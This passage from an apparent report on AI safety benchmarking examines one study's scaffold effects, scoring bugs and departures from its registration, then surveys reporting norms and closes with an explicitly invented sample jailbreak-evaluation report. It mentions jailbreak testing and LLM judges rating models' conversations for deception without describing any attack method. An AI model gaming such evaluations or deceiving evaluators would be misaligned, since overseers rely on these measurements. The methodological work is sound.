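### Eighteen specifications and 384

Gringras's primary specification curve covers every combination of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, which gives 18 specifications. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. Its odds ratio (the odds of a safe answer under map-reduce divided by the odds under direct prompting) ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. The multi-agent effect was significant in 15 specifications and the ReAct effect in 12.

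The larger curve varies nine choices over 384 specifications, of which 256 include map-reduce. The odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those 256 and significantly below 1 in 233 (91% of the 256). This curve is exploratory. The registered plan was for 1,000 to 2,000 specifications covering 29 choices, and the two curves together cover only part of it.

A result of 18 out of 18 is weaker support than it sounds, because the specifications share most of their answers and none of them restores the missing options or changes the rule for reading an answer letter. In one of Gringras's tests, changing that rule to take the last valid letter in a reply raised Llama 4's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%, because the model discusses several options before choosing.

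The curves also did not reveal two bugs in a side experiment on commercial agent software. In one, the program searched for a single capital letter and read the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer, which created most of a 48-percentage-point gap between two products. In the other, the prompt left out BBQ's answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown" and the software appeared to have made every model biased. Gringras found both bugs by reading prompts and answers.

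### Checking the study against its registration

Gringras lists nine points on which the study departed from the plan or seemed to. The registration also shows which predictions failed. Gringras expected scaffolds to leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 percentage points. Gringras also predicted that the multi-agent scaffold would increase refusals of harmless requests, but the rise from 30.9% to 32.0% was too small to confirm this. Without a dated plan, an author could have claimed to have predicted the drop in TruthfulQA scores.

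The plan didn't prevent a basic mix-up. The first 500 items labelled as a sycophancy test were factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, so they couldn't measure sycophancy. Gringras rightly replaced them with items in which the user states an opinion, and registered the change in an addendum. Gringras kept the factual items as a control, but only decided on that role later.

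Gringras added Mistral Large 2 to the five registered models before unblinding the results, which left little room to pick a model that suited the conclusion. The plan also called for a mixed model, in which each item has its own difficulty, but Gringras used the clustered logistic regression instead. Nobody has fitted both to compare the results. The map-reduce effect is too large for the choice of method to matter much, but the ReAct and multi-agent effects are small enough that their statistical significance might depend on it.

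A configuration error may matter more, because it set the limit to 1,024 tokens everywhere when scaffolded answers should have had up to 2,048. Of Gemini's logged answers to the refusal tests, 42% ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, compared with under 2% for GPT-5.2, so the limit may have cut off many of Gemini's answers. Leaving Gemini out shrinks the ReAct effect from −0.8 to −0.4 percentage points and makes it non-significant (p = 0.109). The significant ReAct result might therefore come from Gemini's truncated answers.

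The October version also excludes 2,696 of the 62,808 answers. Of these, 2,000 are sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro that actually came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Naming the exact model in a registration can't stop a provider or a faulty setting from supplying another, but researchers can later check the logs against the registration.

The follow-up experiments also changed status. In February, Gringras described the format experiment as separately preregistered and confirmatory, and reported that it had survived all 18 attempts to falsify it, but in October Gringras called it exploratory. Gringras had fixed the design before collecting the answers, which rules out changing the items or formats afterwards, but no independent dated record shows that the criteria for passing the checks were also set beforehand. Some of the checks were audits by an Opus 4.6 agent, and no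 human confirmed them.

The experiment on review instructions had its own registration. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras said the experiment would use a fresh sample, but all 600 items turned out to be in the main dataset too, and Gringras didn't run the registered tests. The October version therefore presents the experiment's results as descriptive.

### What changed between February and October

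| Result | February | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of map-reduce | −7.3 pp | −7.3 pp |
| Answers that resisted the user's opinion, direct prompting | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| BBQ format gap | 16.2 pp | 4.8 pp |
| Loss recovered by keeping the options | 40–89% | 0–91% |
| Variation explained by the benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Composite reliability | 0.000 | 0.251 |

The change in the second row comes from removing the wrong Gemini model. That model had resisted the user only 6.0% of the time, the lowest rate of the six, so the average rose without it.

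It also explains the change in composite reliability, which estimates how well a model's average safety score would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds. A value of 1 means the average reflects stable differences between models, and 0 means it reflects none. In the February data, Gemini scored very well on three benchmarks and worst on sycophancy, which made the models' order look inconsistent. Removing the wrong answers left Gemini without a sycophancy score, so Gringras left it out of the calculation. The same calculation on the data before the exclusions still gives 0.00.

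Gringras had used the estimate of zero to argue that composite safety scores are unreliable. The February interval, from 0 to 0.752, was too wide to support that claim, and the October interval is wider still, from 0 to 0.879. With five models and four benchmarks, the data can't show whether the composite is useless or very good. That uncertainty is a reason not to base a deployment decision on this composite, though a weaker reason than proof that it fails.

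The BBQ revision is harder to trace. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%, a change of about 68 of 600 answers. Gringras reported a spread of 8.4 pp between models in February, so none can have scored above about 90% then. In October none scored below 90%, so all five models must have gained. This points to a fault that affected every model, such as a wrong answer key for about seven of the 60 items, rather than one model's formatting. The gap between the open-ended and multiple-choice scores reported in February was more than three times the current estimate, and the models' behaviour did not cause the difference.

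The effect of map-reduce, the registered question, hardly changed. The claims that changed most came from the format experiment, the reliability estimate and the explanation of the map-reduce effect, where Gringras had more freedom or less data.

### Who has checked it

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models in the study, and declares this as a conflict of interest. Small decisions about prompts and answer formats could have favoured Opus unintentionally. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect from −7.3 to −5.6 pp and makes the ReAct and multi-agent effects non-significant. Excluding it removes its scores but not any influence it had on how the software treats the other models. An earlier version of the paper stated that Opus never judged its own answers, but the October version reports 663 records in which it did. These records were used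 to check the main judge, not to set the published scores.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. Gringras has asked for one with software built on a different model, and has released the code. A simpler first step would be to rescore the stored multiple-choice answers with a newly written program, which would test the BBQ correction without new model runs.

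## Reporting enough for others to check the conclusion

How far outsiders can check a benchmark result depends on what the researchers release. A written description of the method lets readers judge whether the choices were sensible. The code and prompts let them rerun the test. The model's answer to each item lets them reanalyse the result without running a model.

A description of a test is the easiest thing to publish and the least useful for finding faults. The American, British and Singaporean institutes shared code and logs from their maths test and found that one harness was misreading or cutting off answers. Each institute could have truthfully described its test as eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and readers would not have learned of these faults.

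Code alone isn't enough to check a result once the provider withdraws the model, and rerunning an agent benchmark can cost more than $10,000. Stored answers remain usable and cost little to rescore, but checkers also need the prompts. Gringras read the prompts and answers together and discovered that a program had left out BBQ's answer options, so it's worth storing each prompt exactly as the model received it.

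Item-level scores are useful even if the text has to stay private. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. A reader can work out an interval for each score (74% to 89% for the first) but not for the difference, which depends on how many questions only one of the models got right. A list of which question numbers each model got right would supply that count.

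### What the main norms require

NIST's guidance on running benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, was still a draft in mid-2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft in January and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Researchers at Princeton University replied that the guidance should treat reliability as a separate objective because accuracy alone isn't enough.

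*Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. Evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This record would show many of the specifications they tried. It would not reveal a fragile result if the evaluator ran only one set-up, because there would be no changes to record.

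In a companion report on the statistics, NIST AI 800-3, NIST staff analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks. They used mixed models, which separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. According to a summary by Future Ethics, they want evaluators to state their statistical assumptions and in some cases to report more than one statistical model. This helps with the last stage of an analysis but not with the choice of prompt or harness.

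The most detailed standard for developers' own reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. To meet one of its 28 criteria, developers must either report results under major variations, such as weaker safeguards or different tools, or state that they ran none. Changing only the sampling settings usually doesn't count as a major variation. Another criterion requires developers to state what result would have disproved their conclusion and whether they preregistered it.

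The most thorough reporting template is the GRID card, which Li and colleagues published with their 612 results. It records the exact settings, the score under those settings, the lowest, mean and highest scores over a named set of configurations, how often the model switches between passing and failing, how stable the ranking is, and what the evaluator did not vary. For Qwen on BBQ, the card would show a range of 33.1% to 86.0% beside the evaluator's headline score. It has no field for sampling error over the items, so it needs a confidence interval as well.

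Every Eval Ever is a shared, machine-readable file format for evaluation settings and results, including results for individual items. Evaluators can convert output from HELM, Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness into this format.

| Norm | Version | Results under other specifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 and the network's guide | Draft, January 2026; guide, July 2026 | In the guide, each change to the protocol and its effect |
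| NIST AI 800-3 | Report, early 2026 | Sometimes more than one statistical model |
| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | Major variations, or a statement that there were none |
| GRID card | Preprint, May 2026 | Range of scores, and stability of pass marks and rankings |
| Every Eval Ever | Launched February 2026 | Whatever runs people submit |

All of these are voluntary. European law addresses method more directly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) notes that the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance with the Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". That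 requirement would rule out a score caused by a token limit, for example. As the Network summarises it, though, it doesn't oblige developers to publish stored answers or report a second specification.

### Why one specification is not enough

A developer can describe its set-up accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, and the report stated that each question had a single correct option. When the test's makers used their own harder format, in which a model must find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the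 format may not explain the whole difference in results.

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, show the same problem with LLM judges. Their software runs an audit directly from a written specification, so the description can't drift away from the code, as it had for eight of the 72 settings that Berriche and colleagues checked. They had three models hold 120 simulated conversations each, then had each model judge all the conversations for deception. The table gives the percentage of conversations judged free of it:

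| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 comes first, second or last depending on the judge. Rejudging its conversations with the same judge gave 81% to 83%, and collecting new conversations gave 82% to 87%, so noise can't explain most of these differences. Any single row published alone would have looked like a clear ranking, even with a perfect description of how Fogliato and colleagues produced it.

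### What evaluators actually disclose

The largest audit of reporting is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It checked whether a few basic settings needed to rerun the evaluation were reported for each combination of model, benchmark and metric.

| Finding | Sample | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
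| At least one basic setting missing | 50,461 combinations | 96.5% |
| Token limit missing | The same | 95.6% |
| Temperature missing | The same | 93.9% |
| Basic settings filled in by developers | 180 model–benchmark pairs | 0.0% |
| Basic settings filled in by outside evaluators | The same 180 pairs | 16.6% |
| Only one party reports a result | 49,865 model–benchmark pairs | 98.2% |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 181 groups of results | 51.9% |

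The two extra fields for agent benchmarks, which describe the agent's plan and limits, were always empty. The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented, with the equivalent of about three of 28 fields filled in at the median. The preregistration link field was empty for every benchmark.

These rates probably overstate the secrecy somewhat. Reuel and colleagues filled their database partly by collecting scores from leaderboards, so a temperature that a developer reported in a PDF could still count as missing. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, which can make two runs of one model differ by that much on a benchmark as small as GPQA-Diamond. But readers who rely on leaderboards still lack the information that the database counts as missing.

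Reed and colleagues checked the developers' reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, against STREAM's criteria. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The documentation for individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

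One of the seven unmet criteria was a full account of how the developer prompted the model and what tools it had, which is consistent with the empty fields in the larger audit. The others included an example question and a statement of what would have disproved the conclusion. All three reports predate STREAM, so they show how developers reported before the standard, not whether they follow it. Reed and colleagues chose reports with unusually detailed documentation, and all three researchers had helped write the standard. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object.

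Benchmark papers disclose little about the limits of their benchmarks. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 72 (34%) specify risks they don't cover. It also found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures, typically without a confidence interval.

Requiring disclosure may not be enough. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe an economics journal that required authors to archive their data. A 2006 study found archive entries for only 68 of the 266 papers that needed one, and was able to replicate just 14 of 62 empirical studies. A journal or leaderboard could prevent missing entries by refusing to publish a result until someone has opened the files and run the code.

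### Reasons to withhold, and partial remedies

Publishing test items spoils them for later use, because they end up in the training data of new models. ISED argues that evaluators need to hold back a large proportion of a test, since a developer can use the released items to generate similar ones for training. If a model does much better on public items than on comparable private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started testing models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

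When test items are private, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Berriche and colleagues confirmed 238 wrong answers in the keys of public cybersecurity benchmarks, which no outsider could have done for a private test. Reed and colleagues describe a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions require factual recall or planning. Readers could learn a lot from one sample question, with details removed if necessary, and publishing it would barely help anyone train on the test.

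Evaluators can also publish scores without the items. METR keeps most of its tasks private but releases pass-or-fail results for individual runs, which let other researchers fit new curves and recompute intervals. But checking whether the software marked a run correctly requires the transcript.

Some answers are too dangerous to publish because a successful jailbreak may have drawn out working instructions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer. An institute's statement is stronger evidence if the institute rescored a sample of the answers than if it only read the developer's account, so the institute should state which it did. For a hazardous file such as a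 jailbreak prompt, evaluators can include a hash in the public plan. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The institute can later use it to confirm that the evaluator used the file specified in the plan.

The length of reporting forms is also a problem. Reuel and colleagues found 730 recommendations in the 52 papers they reviewed, and point out that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. A team rushing to release a model might complete a long form by copying the last one. The harness already has settings such as the token limit and can write them to a file. An evaluator's limited time is best spent explaining what software can't, such as why they chose one judge over another.

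Evaluators can still mislead when they report a range of specifications. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can make a score look stable by choosing a narrow set of configurations for the GRID card, and they suggest that someone other than the party making the claim govern the card. Registering the set in advance would help, and so would having another group rerun the evaluation with its own choices. Such reruns are still rare. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of the pairs have results from only one party.

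### A sample report

Suppose that two analysts had carried out the invented HarmBench plan from the discussion of preregistration. Their results, also invented, would fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim tested | Model B gives harmful answers to a smaller share of requests than model A when an attacker uses this jailbreak once. |
| Plan | Link to the public registration of 8 January 2027, three days before we collected the first answer. |
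| Primary result | Harmful answers to 71 of 394 requests for A (18.0%) and 47 for B (11.9%). Difference −6.1 pp, 95% interval −10.3 to −1.9. |
| Repeats | Two reruns of the same set-up gave −5.3 and −6.9 pp. |
| Other specifications | Twelve in all: the registered scoring or either of two other LLM judges, no system prompt or the developer's default, and a strict or lenient standard of harm. Differences from −8.4 to +1.5 pp, median −5.1. B is lower in ten. |
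| What reverses the result | The third judge with the lenient standard, under either system prompt (+0.8 and +1.5 pp). |
| A related question | With ten attempts per request, 41.1% for A and 44.2% for B. Difference +3.0 pp, interval −2.3 to +8.4. |
| Checks | We dropped six requests after errors. Among 100 unflagged answers from each model, readers found two harmful ones for A and one for B. |
| Deviations | Before collecting answers, we added a rule to draw no conclusion if more than five of a model's 100 unflagged answers were harmful. |
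| Released | Code, settings, and the score for every request under all 12 specifications. A government institute holds the answers and has rescored 50 from each model. |
| Conclusion | B resisted a single attempt better in the registered test, but one judge reverses this under a lenient standard. We found no advantage for B against ten attempts. |

The confidence interval and the range over specifications have separate rows because the interval covers only sampling error. The test with ten attempts has its own row because it concerns a more persistent attacker.

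Fogliato and colleagues suggest not basing a decision on a gap between two systems if reasonable changes of specification shift it by more than the gap itself. Here the largest shift is 7.6 pp and the gap is 6.1 pp, so the result fails their test even though the interval excludes zero. A company choosing between A and B would benefit from having people read the answers on which the third judge disagrees with the others. If most of those answers are harmless, the analysts have a reason to exclude that judge, and they should report the result both with and without it.
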